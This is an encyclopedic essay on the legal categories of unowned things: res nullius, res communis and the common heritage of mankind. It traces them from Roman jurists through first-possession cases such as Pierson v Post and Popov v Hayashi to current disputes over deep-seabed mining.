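# Res nullius, res communis and the common heritage of mankind: the legal categories of unowned things

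## What does it mean to say that a thing has no owner?

Res nullius, res communis and the common heritage of mankind are three legal categories for things that have no owner. A res nullius (Latin for "nobody's thing"), such as a wild deer, becomes the property of whoever first takes possession of it. A res communis (plural res communes), such as the air or the sea, is open to everyone's use, and no one can own it as a whole. The common heritage of mankind is the status of an area or resource that no state or person may appropriate and that an institution manages for the benefit of all. The main example is the minerals of the deep seabed. Newer texts call this status the "common heritage of humankind".

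Res nullius and res communis come from Roman law, while the common heritage of mankind dates from a debate at the United Nations in the 1960s. Most things fall into none of these categories because somebody owns them. According to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Acquisition of Title by Operation of Law*, taking ownerless things is now an unimportant way of acquiring property, since the world is already more or less shared out. That is largely true of furniture and farmland, but much less true of the deep seabed or the asteroids, where almost nothing has ever had an owner and companies now hope to mine.

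### The parts of ownership

Breaking ownership into its parts helps show what an unowned thing lacks. The usual terms for those parts come from the American jurist Hohfeld (1919), who complained in *Hohfeld on Rights* that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations between people. A right in his strict sense is a claim on someone else. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, Y owes X a duty to stay off. A liberty (Hohfeld mostly wrote "privilege") is the absence of a duty. X may walk on the land because X has no duty to keep off it. A power is the ability to change legal relations by one's own act, as a seller does by selling. An immunity is protection against someone else's power.

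Ownership of a physical thing typically combines several entitlements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004, revised January 2026) lists a liberty to use the thing, a right to exclusive possession of it, a power to license others (as when a homeowner invites a guest to dinner) and a power to transfer title to someone else. In *Property and Business*, the philosopher van der Vossen uses a car to show how each part of ownership can be violated or removed separately. A thief violates the owner's right to exclude, a ban on sales removes the power to transfer, and a government that wrongfully expropriates the car violates an immunity.

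Van der Vossen also counts wrongfully preventing the owner from driving as a denial of the liberty to use. In Hohfeld's stricter terms that is not quite right, because a liberty to use something does not include a right against interference. This distinction matters for unowned things. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling X that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise not to interfere. If X eats the salad, he wrongs nobody, and if one of the owners grips the dish so tightly that X cannot get at it, that owner does not wrong X either.

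If the law lets two hunters pursue the same deer, each is free to take it, and neither can complain merely because the other takes it first. Once one of them captures the deer, he has a right that the other leave it alone, which is much more than the liberty he started with.

Theorists disagree about whether any one part is essential to ownership. Some describe ownership as a "bundle of rights" that the law can put together in many ways, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even they usually treat the right to exclude as the most important. Van der Vossen thinks that a particular property right might lack almost any of the parts, but that a society that generally abolished use, exclusion and exchange would no longer have a system of property. This dispute matters little where a thing has no owner, because on either view nobody holds title to it. Nobody can sell it, leave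 it to their children or, as owner, order everyone else to keep away. Whether people are at liberty to use it is a separate question.

### Four questions that "unowned" leaves open

Saying that a thing has no owner does not settle who may use it, whether anyone may become its owner, whether anyone may own what comes out of it, or who decides these matters. The three categories differ on these points.

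| Category and example | Who may use it? | May anyone become its owner? | May anyone own its products? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res nullius: a wild deer | Anyone whom the law allows to hunt it | Yes, by capturing it | Yes, the meat and hide go with the captured deer | After capture, the owner |
| Res communis: the open sea | Everyone | No | Yes, a fish belongs to whoever lawfully catches it | Each user, within shared rules |
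| Common heritage of mankind: the minerals of the deep seabed | Those whom the managing institution admits | No, not while the minerals lie in the seabed | Yes, once a miner has recovered them under the institution's rules | The institution, on behalf of all |

The column on products depends on a distinction between a place and what is taken from it. People own the fish they have taken out of the sea, even though nobody can own the sea itself. Without that distinction, a ban on owning the sea would also prevent fishmongers from owning the fish they sell.

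The open sea and the seabed minerals differ chiefly in the last column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes common property from collective property. Common property, such as a village pasture, is available to every member of the community, and any restrictions are meant to keep access fair and prevent overuse. With collective property, the community as a whole decides how the thing is used. The open sea is more like the pasture, since a ship needs nobody's permission to cross it. The seabed minerals are closer to collective property. The parties to the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) control mineral activities in the deep seabed through the International Seabed Authority, which decides who may explore and mine there. The comparison is loose, because a village may well own its pasture, whereas no community owns the sea.

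### Why "nobody owns it" does not mean "anybody may own it"

A thing has no owner when no one currently holds title to it. It does not follow that whoever takes it becomes its owner, even if taking it wrongs nobody. For that to be true, each person must have the power to make himself the owner by taking the thing, and so to place everyone else under a duty to leave it alone.

Hohfeld called the absence of a power a "disability". A thing can have no owner while everyone is under a disability to acquire it, as with the open sea. A ship may anchor in mid-ocean, and other ships must not ram it while it lies there, but its captain does not acquire that patch of water and cannot sell it. Everyone else has a corresponding immunity, because no one can shut them out of the sea by claiming it.

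The same gap appears in ordinary law. Under the German Civil Code's *Subtitle 5. Appropriation*, a person who takes possession of an ownerless movable thing as his own acquires ownership of it, unless the law prohibits the taking or the taking injures another person's right to appropriate the thing. A wild deer is ownerless under the Code as long as it is free, but German hunting law reserves the game on a piece of land to the holder of the hunting right there. A poacher who shoots a deer therefore does not become the owner of the carcass. Nobody owned the deer before the shot, not even the holder of the hunting right, who had only an exclusive power to become its owner.

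In other cases the law withholds the power from everyone. Lawyers use the term res extra commercium for a thing that the law withdraws from private ownership and trade. Getzler's *Roman Ideas of Land Ownership* describes how the Roman jurists classed temples and tombs as belonging to nobody, even though no one could acquire them or put them to private use.

In the Roman view, as Getzler explains it, the sea and the air are not open to private ownership because people cannot bring them under private control, or because by natural law they should not. The first reason depends on what people are able to fence, patrol or dig up, so a new machine may remove it. The second would then have to be justified separately. The sociologist Émile Durkheim, whom Getzler quotes, held that the limits of ownership depend more on law and public opinion than on the physical nature of things: "A certain thing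 which yesterday could not be appropriated, may be so today". He added that the reverse can also happen.

The risk that people will fight over a valuable thing is a reason to have some rule about who may use or own it, but not necessarily a rule that gives it to the first taker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the similar claim that societies need private property to avoid conflict, and replies that the need for peace supports having property rules of some kind, of which private property is only one. A rule that gives seabed minerals to the first company to reach them might prevent a fight, but so might a licensing body or a flat ban on mining. Choosing between them takes further reasons, such as fairness or what each rule would encourage people to do.

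### Ownership and sovereignty

Ownership is a private right in a thing, while sovereignty is a state's authority over a territory and the people in it. A farmer who owns land in France can keep strangers out and can sell the farm to a Belgian, but the land remains under French sovereignty. France can tax the farm, limit what the farmer builds on it and, with compensation, expropriate a strip of it for a railway, but it owns none of the land until it does so. As van der Vossen points out, an owner may have full power to sell and still lack immunity against expropriation.

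Ownership and sovereignty can exist without each other. A wild deer in a French forest has no owner, although France has sovereignty over the forest. A tuna in the hold of a trawler in mid-ocean has an owner, although the water beneath the ship has neither an owner nor a sovereign.

People have long confused ownership with the power to govern, and the history of landholding partly explains why. The Roman word for ownership, dominium, meant lordship, but in Getzler's account Roman landowners were equals, and none had legal jurisdiction over his neighbours. The English common law, by contrast, long treated landownership as bringing political and judicial power over other people. When the landlord also runs the court, it is hard to see that who owns a field and who governs there are separate questions.

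Confusing sovereignty with ownership does the most harm when a thing lacks one or the other. Terra nullius is land under no sovereign that international law recognises, and so open to acquisition by occupation. Even if a colonising state were right that a territory had no such sovereign, the people living there could still own their houses and fields under their own customs. A treaty bars states from claiming the Moon as territory, and lawyers disagree about whether a private company may still own what it digs up there.

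### From Gaius to the seabed disputes

The categories took shape over a long period, with a gap of more than a thousand years in the middle of the list.

- **About 160:** The Roman law teacher Gaius writes his *Institutes*, a textbook that separates things under divine law, which belong to nobody, from things under human law, which generally have an owner but may have none.
- **533:** The emperor Justinian issues his own *Institutes*, based on those of Gaius, together with the *Digest*, a vast compilation of the jurists. Through these books the Roman categories reach later European law.
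- **1609:** The Dutch lawyer Hugo Grotius publishes *Mare Liberum* ("The Free Sea"), in which he argues that Portugal cannot own the ocean or close the route to the East Indies.
- **1967:** Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposes that the deep seabed should be the common heritage of mankind. UNCLOS adopts the principle in 1982, but the United States never joins the treaty.
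- **April 2025:** President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 14285, which directs US agencies to facilitate deep-seabed mining under American law, including beyond national jurisdiction. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon announces that it will seek to mine through its US subsidiary.
- **June 2026:** Another of the firm's subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources, sues the International Seabed Authority to stop it from cancelling an exploration contract, as Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reported.
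- **July 2026:** The Seabed Disputes Chamber, which is part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, issues interim orders in that case and a parallel one. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), these are the first contentious proceedings ever to come before the Chamber, and the orders leave the merits undecided.

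The American applications raise a question about the power to acquire. Mathlouthi (2026) observes in *The plume carries no flag* that scholars have mostly asked whether a state outside UNCLOS can obtain good title to the nodules, the metal-rich lumps on the deep seabed. Mathlouthi wrote in October 2026 that the United States had already begun to license their commercial recovery. That was slightly early for The Metals Company, which was still waiting for its permit on 9 November. The company said it expected the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to decide by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

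## How did Roman jurists sort the things that nobody owned?

The Roman jurists sorted unowned things in more than one way. Gaius asked whether a thing came under divine or human law. Marcian, a jurist of the early third century, set apart a class of things common to all people. Justinian's lawyers began their account of property with Marcian's scheme. For all these writers, "belonging to nobody" covered both things that no one could ever own and things that anyone could take.

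### Things under divine law and things under human law

Gaius, in his *Institutes*, opens the law of things by contrasting things that are in private ownership with things that are not. Milazzo (2015) reports in *Res in Commercio and Res Extra Commercium* that scholars still argue about whether the second group means things that nobody can own or things that nobody owns at the moment. One of them, Scherillo, favoured the latter reading, because Gaius goes on to mention an inheritance that no heir has yet taken up. The goods in such an inheritance have no owner until the heir accepts it.

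Gaius's leading division set apart things under divine law. Temples were sacred things and belonged to the gods above. Only the Roman people could make a thing sacred, through a law or a decree of the senate. Tombs were religious things and belonged to the gods below. A landowner could make his own ground religious, and so end his ownership of it, by burying a body there, such as his father's, provided the burial was his responsibility. Most jurists thought this did not work in the provinces, where the soil belonged to the Roman people or the emperor and the occupier had no ownership to give up. City walls and gates were also under divine law "to a certain extent".

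Gaius divides things under human law into public and private. Public things belong to the community as a whole, not to any individual. He does not say where the sea and the air fit in this division.

### The five classes in Justinian's *Institutes*

Marcian wrote that some things are common to all by natural law, some belong to a community, some belong to no one, and most belong to individuals. In Scott's (1932) English translation, the second book of *Justinian's Institutes* opens with the same list and adds public things.

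| Class | Examples | What a private person could acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all | Air, running water, the sea, the shore | Fish, birds and gems he took there, and a building on the shore while it stood |
| Public | Rivers, harbours | Fish he caught there |
| Belonging to a corporate body | A city's theatres and racecourses | Nothing beyond the use of them |
| Belonging to no one | Temples, tombs and city walls, but also wild animals | No temple, tomb or wall, but any wild animal he captured |
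| Belonging to individuals | Clothing, gold and most other things | The thing itself, for instance by buying or inheriting it |

Natural law here means rules that everyone learns from reason or nature. The jurists also use "law of nations" (ius gentium) for rules that all peoples share, not for law between states. The Ames Foundation, a legal history foundation at Harvard, notes that Ulpian, a third-century jurist, distinguished the two but Gaius did not. The texts about the shore use both terms, often for the same rule.

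The distinction between public and corporate things is slight. Gaius had one class where Justinian has two, and Romeo quotes the legal historian Falcon's warning that nobody can match Marcian's divisions to those of Gaius. But corporate ownership had a definite meaning. A slave who belonged to a city was not partly the property of each citizen, so the emperors ruled that a court could torture him to get evidence for or against a citizen. The court could not have done this if each citizen had been one of his masters.

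There were also different kinds of public things. Giagnorio (2020), in *Brevi cenni sul regime delle cose in uso pubblico*, separates things that everyone could use from things that a city held for income. Rivers belonged to the first group, and land that a city let to tenants belonged to the second. The banks of a river and the trees on them belonged to the neighbouring landowners, but any boatman could tie up to those trees.

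Roman jurists used the word nullius ("nobody's") for both temples and wild animals, but the law treated them differently. Nobody could become the owner of a temple by occupying it, and if the building came down, the ground under it remained sacred. Justinian banned the sale of consecrated property except to ransom captives. A wild boar, however, became the property of the first person to catch it, and if it escaped completely, it was nobody's again.

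### The sea is common, but the fish belongs to the fisherman

Marcian names four common things: the air, running water, the sea and, "hence", the shores of the sea. The shore is on the list only because people need it to reach and use the sea. Justinian's *Institutes* extend the shore to the highest point the tide reaches in winter.

Dursi (2024), in *Common (and Collective) Property*, argues that Marcian's list of common things was complete. Marcian ends his examples of corporate things with "and the like", but adds no such phrase to the common things. The argument would be stronger if Marcian's book survived whole, instead of in extracts that Justinian's editors chose. Dursi also argues that the class existed because nature supplies these things to everyone and people need them to survive.

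The jurists met that need by treating the place differently from its products. Fish in the sea, birds in the air and gems on the beach were nobody's, and they went to whoever picked them up or caught them. (The next section deals with what counts as catching.)

Dursi traces the free taking of fish to the common status of the sea. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Gaius gives wild animals to their captor wherever he catches them, even on another man's land (Digest extracts translated in Scott 1932, *The Digest or Pandects*). The landowner could order a hunter off, but he did not own birds just because they were flying over his field. Antoninus Pius told some bird-catchers that it was unreasonable to catch birds on other people's land against the owners' wishes, but Dursi stresses that he did not forbid it.

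Two rules applied to fishing at sea. A fish had no owner until someone caught it, because it was wild. The sea was common to all, so no landowner could order a fisherman away. On a private lake the first rule was of little use to a stranger, because the owner of the lake could forbid him to fish there.

### How the law kept the shore open

Romans with coastal villas tried to stop people from fishing in front of their property. Antoninus Pius, emperor from 138 to 161, dealt with one such quarrel in a rescript (an emperor's written reply on a point of law) to the fishermen of Formiae and Capena. Marcian gives the rule that nobody may keep a person from going to the shore to fish, as long as he stays clear of houses, other buildings and monuments. Ulpian writes that emperors had very often issued rescripts to this effect, which suggests that villa owners kept trying to stop the fishing.

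A fisherman who was turned away could sue for insult (actio iniuriarum), as could someone who had been beaten or publicly abused. Ulpian reports that Pomponius, a second-century jurist, allowed this. Most jurists compared the case with keeping a man out of the public baths or refusing to let him sit in the theatre. Ulpian then takes the harder case of a man fishing directly in front of someone's house. He writes that people had no legal right to forbid this, though they had come to assume they did, and that the fisherman could sue them.

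A fisherman kept from fishing in the sea lost a day's catch, but he could not sue as an owner because he owned no part of the sea. Scott's translation shows that Ulpian also denied him the interdict that protected public places against harmful works, an order issued by the praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil justice. He could sue only for insult, a wrong done to him personally, because he had as much right to be there as anyone.

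In Hohfeld's terms, the fisherman had both a liberty to fish and a right not to be obstructed, so a villa owner who barred his way to the water wronged him. In Hohfeld's shrimp salad example, by contrast, the owners let someone eat the salad but don't agree not to interfere, so they don't wrong him if they stop him from eating it.

There were exceptions, such as the private right over part of the sea that the jurist Paul discusses. He grants the holder of such a right the interdict that ordinarily protected a possessor of land, but he does not explain how anyone acquired the right.

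Much later, the Byzantine emperor Leo VI abolished the fishermen's protection. *The New Constitutions of the Emperor Leo* (Scott, 1932) translates the law, in which Leo asks why a man who has acquired coastal land by a good title, and pays tax on it every year, should have to let strangers enjoy its benefits and even pay them damages if he turns them away. He decreed that coastal owners should control the shore as the owner of a house controls its courtyard. The law changed because the emperor took a different view of what landowners deserved, though the sea was no easier to fence than before.

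### The hut on the shore

A building on ordinary land belonged to the owner of the ground, even if somebody else had put it up with his own materials. Nobody owned the beach, so a fisherman who built a hut there owned the hut.

Neratius, writing around the beginning of the second century, explained this by comparing the shore with fish and wild animals. In Scott's translation, the shore is like something that nature has produced and no one has yet owned, rather than like the people's own property. Pomponius reasoned the same way that a man who drives piles into the sea and builds on them owns the building at once, because what belongs to nobody goes to the first occupant. But Neratius held that a man who built a house on a river bank did not own it, presumably because the bank already had an owner. Dursi notes that on other public land a builder needed permission and had to pay the treasury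 a regular charge.

A builder's ownership of the shore was less permanent than a fisherman's ownership of his catch. Marcian says that people who build on the shore own the soil only as long as the building stands. When it collapses, the place returns to its former condition, and if someone else then builds there, the soil becomes his. Marcian compares this to postliminium, the rule by which a Roman who came home from enemy captivity recovered his old legal position. Neratius had also preferred the view that the ground became public again rather than staying with the builder, provided that it was once more part of the shore.

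The fisherman also could not secure the site by occupying it for a long time. A person who had held ordinary land for long enough could often defend his possession on that ground, but Papinian, a jurist active around 200, refused this defence for places that were public under the law of nations. In his example, a man's building on the shore is demolished or abandoned, and another man builds on the same spot. The first man cannot rely on having been there before. Papinian also refused the defence to a man who had for years been the only person to fish in a certain part of a river and wanted to keep somebody else out.

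The other limit was harm to other people. Celsus, a jurist of Hadrian's time, held that piles in the sea belonged to whoever had driven them, but that no one should be allowed to place them where they would damage the shore or make the sea less usable in future. Pomponius wanted the builder to get a decree from the praetor first, and let others stop the work by force if it inconvenienced them. Ulpian, who does not mention a decree, would protect the builder if nobody suffered damage, and otherwise give an interdict to the person who stood to lose.

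It is unclear whether the builder owned the hut. Dursi thinks he had an unusual kind of possession that never became ownership. The remedies partly support this. Paul gave the holder of a private right in the sea an interdict for possessors, and Pomponius denied the builder a civil action. Dursi reads this denial as ruling out even the ordinary claim by which an owner recovered his property. But the Latin refers more narrowly to an action "about the doing" (de faciendo), which may mean only that a builder whom others had stopped could not sue for permission to continue.

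Dursi also points out that no jurist speaks here of full Roman ownership (dominium ex iure Quiritium). Yet Marcian calls the builders domini, "owners", of the soil. It seems simpler to take him literally and treat this as conditional ownership. The fisherman could keep others out of his hut, but he owned the ground only while he kept a building on it.

### Are the categories really Roman?

Many scholars have doubted that common things were ever a serious legal class. In an 1889 letter about an inscription found in Frisia, the German historian Theodor Mommsen called them a category without head or tail. Ubaldo Robbe used the phrase in the title of a 1979 monograph, where he also labelled the category "pseudo-Marcianic". Such suspicion is reasonable in principle, because Marcian's words survive only through Justinian's editors, who were allowed to change what they copied.

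Giuseppe Branca had already defended the class in the early 1940s, arguing that it went back to the classical jurists. Dursi agrees and adds evidence from the imperial rescripts. He argues that if emperors repeatedly had to settle disputes between fishermen and villa owners, the common status of the shore mattered in legal practice as well as in philosophy.

Dursi also looks for an origin long before Marcian. In *Rudens*, a comedy that Plautus wrote around 200 BC, a fisherman nets a trunk from a shipwreck and refuses to give it up. He argues that the fish he catches are his because the sea is common to everyone, so the trunk must be his too. The joke depends on the trunk already having an owner. Dursi infers that the audience must have known the rule about fish to find it funny.

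This is good evidence that the idea was familiar, but weaker evidence that it was a Roman legal category, because Plautus was adapting a Greek play and some of the reasoning may be Greek. Dursi also credits Plautus with precise legal vocabulary, including occupatio and res nullius, but neither expression appears in the lines he quotes. Those lines do contain a phrase for formally claiming a thing as one's own, and the statement that the sea is common to all.

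Scholars also disagree about why public things are missing from Marcian's list in the Digest. Basile (2020) thinks that Marcian deliberately abolished the class and divided its contents between common and corporate things. Dursi replies that Marcian calls rivers and harbours public only a few lines later. He suspects that Justinian's editors cut public things from the list because an extract from Gaius just above had already covered them. Dursi's view is more convincing, since a writer who had just abolished a class would be unlikely to keep using it.

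The jurists were less consistent about the shore than Marcian's list suggests. Neratius thought that nobody yet owned it. Celsus thought that shores under Roman control belonged to the Roman people, and that only the sea and the air were common to everyone. Justinian's *Institutes* call the shore common to all and then, a few sentences later, say that its ownership belongs to no one. Fiorentini (2010) explains this best in *L'acqua da bene economico a «res communis omnium» a bene collettivo*. Common things are defined negatively, as things that nobody may keep anyone else from using. The jurists held to that rule much more firmly than to any name for the class, and when they tried to say positively whose these things were, they wavered between "nobody's" and "public".

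Scholars have similar doubts about res extra commercium. Milazzo argues that the classical jurists did recognise things outside trade, but the exact phrase does not appear in the Roman sources, which refer instead to things "of which there is no commerce". Milazzo is answering Busacca, who dates the classification to the Middle Ages and finds it flourishing in sixteenth-century Basel. There, the index to a 1582 edition of the jurist Alciato used "extra commercium" to summarise a passage in which Alciato had not used the words.

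The historian Andrew Fitzmaurice argues that Rome had a rule of the first taker but no doctrine of res nullius. The texts largely support this. Gaius writes that what belongs to nobody goes to whoever takes it first, and he applies this to animals and to an island that rises out of the sea. But he also writes that temples and tombs belong to nobody, and he cannot have meant that the first taker could own them. The jurists used nullius to say that a thing currently had no owner. Later lawyers used it to name a class of things open to taking, and some, including Grotius, used the Roman texts on the shore to argue about oceans.

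## How does a thing get its first owner, and how does it lose one?

Lawyers call the rule of the first taker occupatio, or first possession. Under this rule, a person becomes the owner of a thing if it can be owned but has no owner, and if he gets actual control of it and intends to own it. A wild boar, unlike a temple, can be owned. A hunter may chase, wound, corner or trap it before he has it in his hands, and most disputes are about which of these steps makes him its owner.

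The jurist Paul wrote that people obtain possession through body and mind together. In Scott's translation of the Digest, a madman who touches a thing does not begin to possess it, any more than a sleeper does when someone puts an object in his hand. Paul did not think intention without control was enough either. He agreed with Sabinus that a landowner who knew of treasure buried in his field did not possess it until he moved it, because before then it was not in his custody. Neratius and Proculus thought the landowner possessed it as soon as he meant to.

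### Boars, bees and tame deer

Proculus, a first-century jurist, answered a letter about whether a boar caught in a hunter's trap had belonged to the hunter before another man let it out. He wanted to know where the trap stood and whether the boar could have struggled free. If the boar was already in the hunter's power, it was his. Once it was back in the woods, it belonged to nobody, so the hunter could no longer claim the boar itself. He could still sue the man who had released it, just as he could sue someone who threw his cup off a ship.

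Paul applied the idea of control to enclosures. People possessed the fish in their ponds and the beasts in their pens, but not the fish in a lake or the wild animals in a hedged wood. Otherwise, he wrote, anyone who bought a wood would possess every animal in it.

A captured animal counted as escaped once it was out of sight or difficult to pursue. A swarm of bees that settled in a man's tree was not his until he shut it in a hive. If it left the hive, it stayed his only while he could see it and follow it without difficulty. The German Civil Code has kept much of this. A swarm becomes ownerless unless the beekeeper pursues it without delay, and he may enter other people's land to follow it.

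The jurists held that deer, pigeons and bees that come and go still belong to their keeper as long as they intend to return, and they inferred the intention from the habit. They did not apply a strict test of control because it would have made a tame deer ownerless every time it wandered into the forest. Chickens and geese were not considered wild, so a frightened goose still belonged to its owner however far it flew, and anyone who kept it for gain was a thief. Scots law now applies much the same rule to escaped farmed fish.

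Medieval lawyers asked how these rules fitted with a landowner's right to keep hunters out. Accursius, whose thirteenth-century notes became the standard commentary on Justinian's texts, wrote that nobody can directly forbid the taking of an ownerless thing, but that a landowner can do so indirectly by forbidding entry. According to the Ames Foundation's *Digest 41.1.1–5 with the Accursian Gloss*, he let the landowner physically resist the intruder and sue him for insult.

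The Romans treated some things as open to capture even though somebody already had a claim to them, because the law did not recognise that claim. Celsus wrote that enemy property in Roman hands belonged to whoever took it first. Gaius wrote that even free people became slaves when an enemy captured them, and that they regained their freedom if they escaped, much as a captured boar did.

### How close does a hunter have to get?

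The jurists disagreed about when a hunter came to own an animal he had wounded badly enough to catch. Trebatius, a contemporary of Cicero, held that the hunter owned it at once and for as long as he kept up the chase, so anyone else who took it for himself during that time committed theft. Most jurists thought that the hunter had to capture the animal first, because many things might prevent him from doing so. Gaius called this the better opinion, and Justinian confirmed it, according to Scott's translation of the *Institutes*.

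The same question came before a New York court in 1805. Lodowick Post was hunting a fox with hounds on a beach. His claim, as given in the report of the Supreme Court of New York, described the beach as "wild and uninhabited, unpossessed and waste land". Pierson saw the chase, killed the fox and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice. Pierson then took the case to the higher court, and the Ames Foundation's *Pierson v. Post* explains that this is why his name comes first. No landowner was involved, and both sides agreed that only possession could make a wild animal somebody's property, so the court had only to decide whether Post's pursuit amounted to possession.

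In *Pierson v Post*, the majority decided that chasing the fox did not make it Post's, and Pierson kept it. Tompkins, writing for the majority, gave certainty and public order as the reasons. If a person could sue merely because he had seen, started or chased an animal first, the rule would be "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation". Tompkins said that a hunter does possess an animal if he mortally wounds it and keeps up the pursuit, or if he nets it so that it cannot escape. He cited Justinian against Post, but on mortal wounds he was closer to Trebatius, since Justinian required the hunter to seize even a badly wounded animal.

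Judge Livingston dissented. He thought the question should have gone to a panel of sportsmen, who would have settled it promptly by their own customs. He argued that the law should encourage hunting foxes because they killed poultry, and that nobody would keep hounds and ride all day if "a saucy intruder" could take the fox at the end. He would have given the fox to a pursuer who had a reasonable prospect of catching it. He also recalled an emperor's compromise, under which a beast chased with large hounds went to the hunter, but one chased with beagles went to whoever caught it.

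Livingston was right that hunters need some reward, but his rule would make a court guess how each chase would have ended. He was sure that Post would have caught the fox. Justinian's lawyers had required capture because nobody can be sure that a chase will succeed. The English Court of Appeal was still citing *Pierson v Post* in 2020, in *Borwick v Clear Water Fisheries*.

Rewarding effort was easier to justify with a whale. Nelson, in *Ghen v. Rich* (1881), describes how crews from Provincetown, Massachusetts, shot fin-back whales from open boats with explosive lances. A dead whale sank at once and rose one to three days later, when it might drift ashore or out to sea. Each crew marked its lances. By Cape Cod custom, anyone who found a whale on the beach sent word to Provincetown, and whoever had killed it came for the blubber and usually paid the finder a small reward.

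Ghen killed a whale on 9 April 1880. Three days later, a man named Ellis found it on a beach 17 miles away. Instead of sending word, as custom required, he sold it at auction to Rich, who boiled down the blubber for oil. Judge Nelson upheld the custom and awarded Ghen $71.05, the value of the oil less the cost of producing it, with interest. He reasoned that Ghen had done the only thing a whaler could do to make the animal his own, and that the trade would end if "any chance finder" could take the profits.

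This is Livingston's argument about incentives, without the uncertainty that worried Tompkins. The whale was already dead, so nobody had to guess whether Ghen would have killed it, and its wound showed any finder that a whaler had killed it. The custom affected few people, and they had accepted it for years. *Swift v. Gifford*, an earlier decision that Nelson cites, had gone further. Under Arctic whalers' custom, a whale belonged to the ship whose harpoon first held in it. The court gave the whale to the ship that had harpooned it first, even though the line was not attached to the boat and another crew caught the whale.

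In *Popov v. Hayashi* (2002), two baseball fans claimed the ball that Barry Bonds had hit in October 2001 for his record 73rd home run of the season. Charlish, a law lecturer, notes that some fans had brought gloves and stood where Bonds hit most of his home runs. Alex Popov had the ball in his glove for an instant before a crowd brought him down. Patrick Hayashi, whom the judge cleared of any part in the assault, picked up the ball.

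Judge Kevin McCarthy held that Major League Baseball had abandoned the ball once Bonds hit it, so it went to whoever first possessed it. He consulted four law professors in a public session at a law school and adopted a strict test. A fan has caught the ball only if he has complete control of it and doesn't drop it after incidental contact with somebody before it stops moving. Popov could not show that he would have held on, so Hayashi would have won outright on that test alone.

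McCarthy thought this unfair because "a band of wrongdoers" had interrupted Popov's attempt (quoted in The Saturday Evening Post's *You Be the Judge*, 2022). He therefore held that someone who takes significant steps towards possession, but whom others unlawfully stop, has a "pre-possessory interest". He ordered the men to sell the ball and divide the money equally. Pierson had simply beaten Post to the fox, whereas the crowd had no right to knock Popov down. The difficulty is that Hayashi, who had done nothing wrong, lost half the ball because of what the crowd did.

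The winning bid for the ball was $450,000, the Associated Press reported, although an auction house had predicted $1 million to $2 million. Time (2007) gives the price as $517,500, which is 15 per cent more and probably includes the auctioneer's commission. Hayashi, a graduate student, had hoped to pay off student loans with his share, but it went on lawyers' fees.

A similar case is before a court in Florida. Shohei Ohtani's 50th home run ball of the 2024 season sold for $4.39 million, and two other fans say they possessed it before the man who sold it (Safferstein, 2026, *Judge Denies Motion to Strike in Ohtani Ball Dispute*). In June 2026 the judge had not yet said whether a jury would hear the case, but remarked that it "could easily be settled" (Bolado, 2026, *Ohtani Ball Fight 'Could Easily Be Settled,' Fla. Judge Says*).

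### Abandoned or only lost?

An owned thing can become ownerless. Accursius, in the Ames Foundation's *Justinian's Institutes with the Accursian Gloss*, writes that a thing may be nobody's by nature, through abandonment or through the passage of time. A boar is nobody's by nature, a discarded chair through abandonment, and a hoard whose owner everyone has forgotten through the passage of time.

An owner abandons a thing if he gives it up intending to own it no longer. If he loses it, he remains its owner. Justinian's example is a thing that falls from a moving carriage without the owner noticing, and the jurists applied the same rule to cargo thrown overboard in a storm. When some stones sank in the Tiber in a shipwreck and were later recovered, Ulpian thought their owner had lost possession of them while they lay in the river, but not ownership.

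In a harder case, wolves carried off some pigs from a man's herdsmen. A neighbouring farmer chased the wolves with his dogs, recovered the pigs and refused to give them back. He could have argued that he had acquired them by a kind of hunting. An escaped boar becomes nobody's, so perhaps a pig does too once a wolf has carried it beyond pursuit. Pomponius was inclined to think that the pigs still belonged to their owner as long as he could recover them. Ulpian agreed and held the farmer liable for theft, even if he had not meant to steal when he set out after the wolves.

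It can be hard to tell whether somebody has abandoned a thing or only put it aside. In 2019 Bavaria's highest court upheld the theft convictions of two students who had taken food from a supermarket's bin. The supermarket had thrown the food away, but it had locked the bin and was paying a firm to dispose of the contents, so the court found that the supermarket had not given up ownership.

Roman jurists also disagreed about when a man who threw something away stopped owning it. Proculus, after whom the Proculian school was named, held that he remained its owner until somebody else took possession of it. Julian, a leading member of the other school, the Sabinians, held that he ceased to own it at once, and that it belonged to nobody until someone took it. Paul agreed with Julian.

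If a man throws a chair into the street and changes his mind before anyone takes it, Proculus holds that he still owns it. Julian holds that he lost ownership when he abandoned it and must acquire it again like any stranger, though nobody can stop him from picking it up. The difference matters more if the thing is a burden. If an owner abandons a dangerous wall and it falls on a neighbour before anyone else takes it, there is still an owner to blame only under Proculus's rule.

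On Proculus's view, abandonment resembles a gift to an unknown person. Justinian's *Institutes* suggest this comparison by introducing abandonment straight after the case of officials who throw presents into a crowd, intending each person to keep what he catches. Yet the same passage states, as Julian did, that a person who discards a thing ceases to own it immediately. An abandoned thing is a res nullius only on Julian's account, because on Proculus's it always has an owner.

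### Treasure

Paul defined treasure as an old deposit of money that nobody remembers, so that it no longer has an owner. Money hidden out of fear or for safekeeping is not treasure, and anyone who takes it is a thief. On the day of the discovery, the two may be indistinguishable both to the finder and in law, since they differ only in whether anyone could still prove a claim to the money.

Paul wrote that treasure belonged to the finder, and did not mention the landowner. But the emperor Hadrian had already laid down the rule that Justinian adopted. A finder kept all the treasure he found on his own land, or by accident in a sacred or religious place. If he found it by accident on another person's land, he gave half to the landowner. If the land was public or belonged to the emperor, that half went to the emperor, the treasury or the city.

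Hadrian's rule departed from pure occupatio by giving the landowner half the treasure even if he had not taken hold of it or known it was there. It also rewarded luck rather than effort, since a finder on another person's land got his half only if he had not been looking for treasure. The jurist Tryphoninus called treasure a gift of fortune and applied this idea to slaves. He thought that if a slave with two joint owners found treasure on a stranger's land, the owners should probably divide the finder's half according to their shares in him.

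### What modern states have taken out of reach

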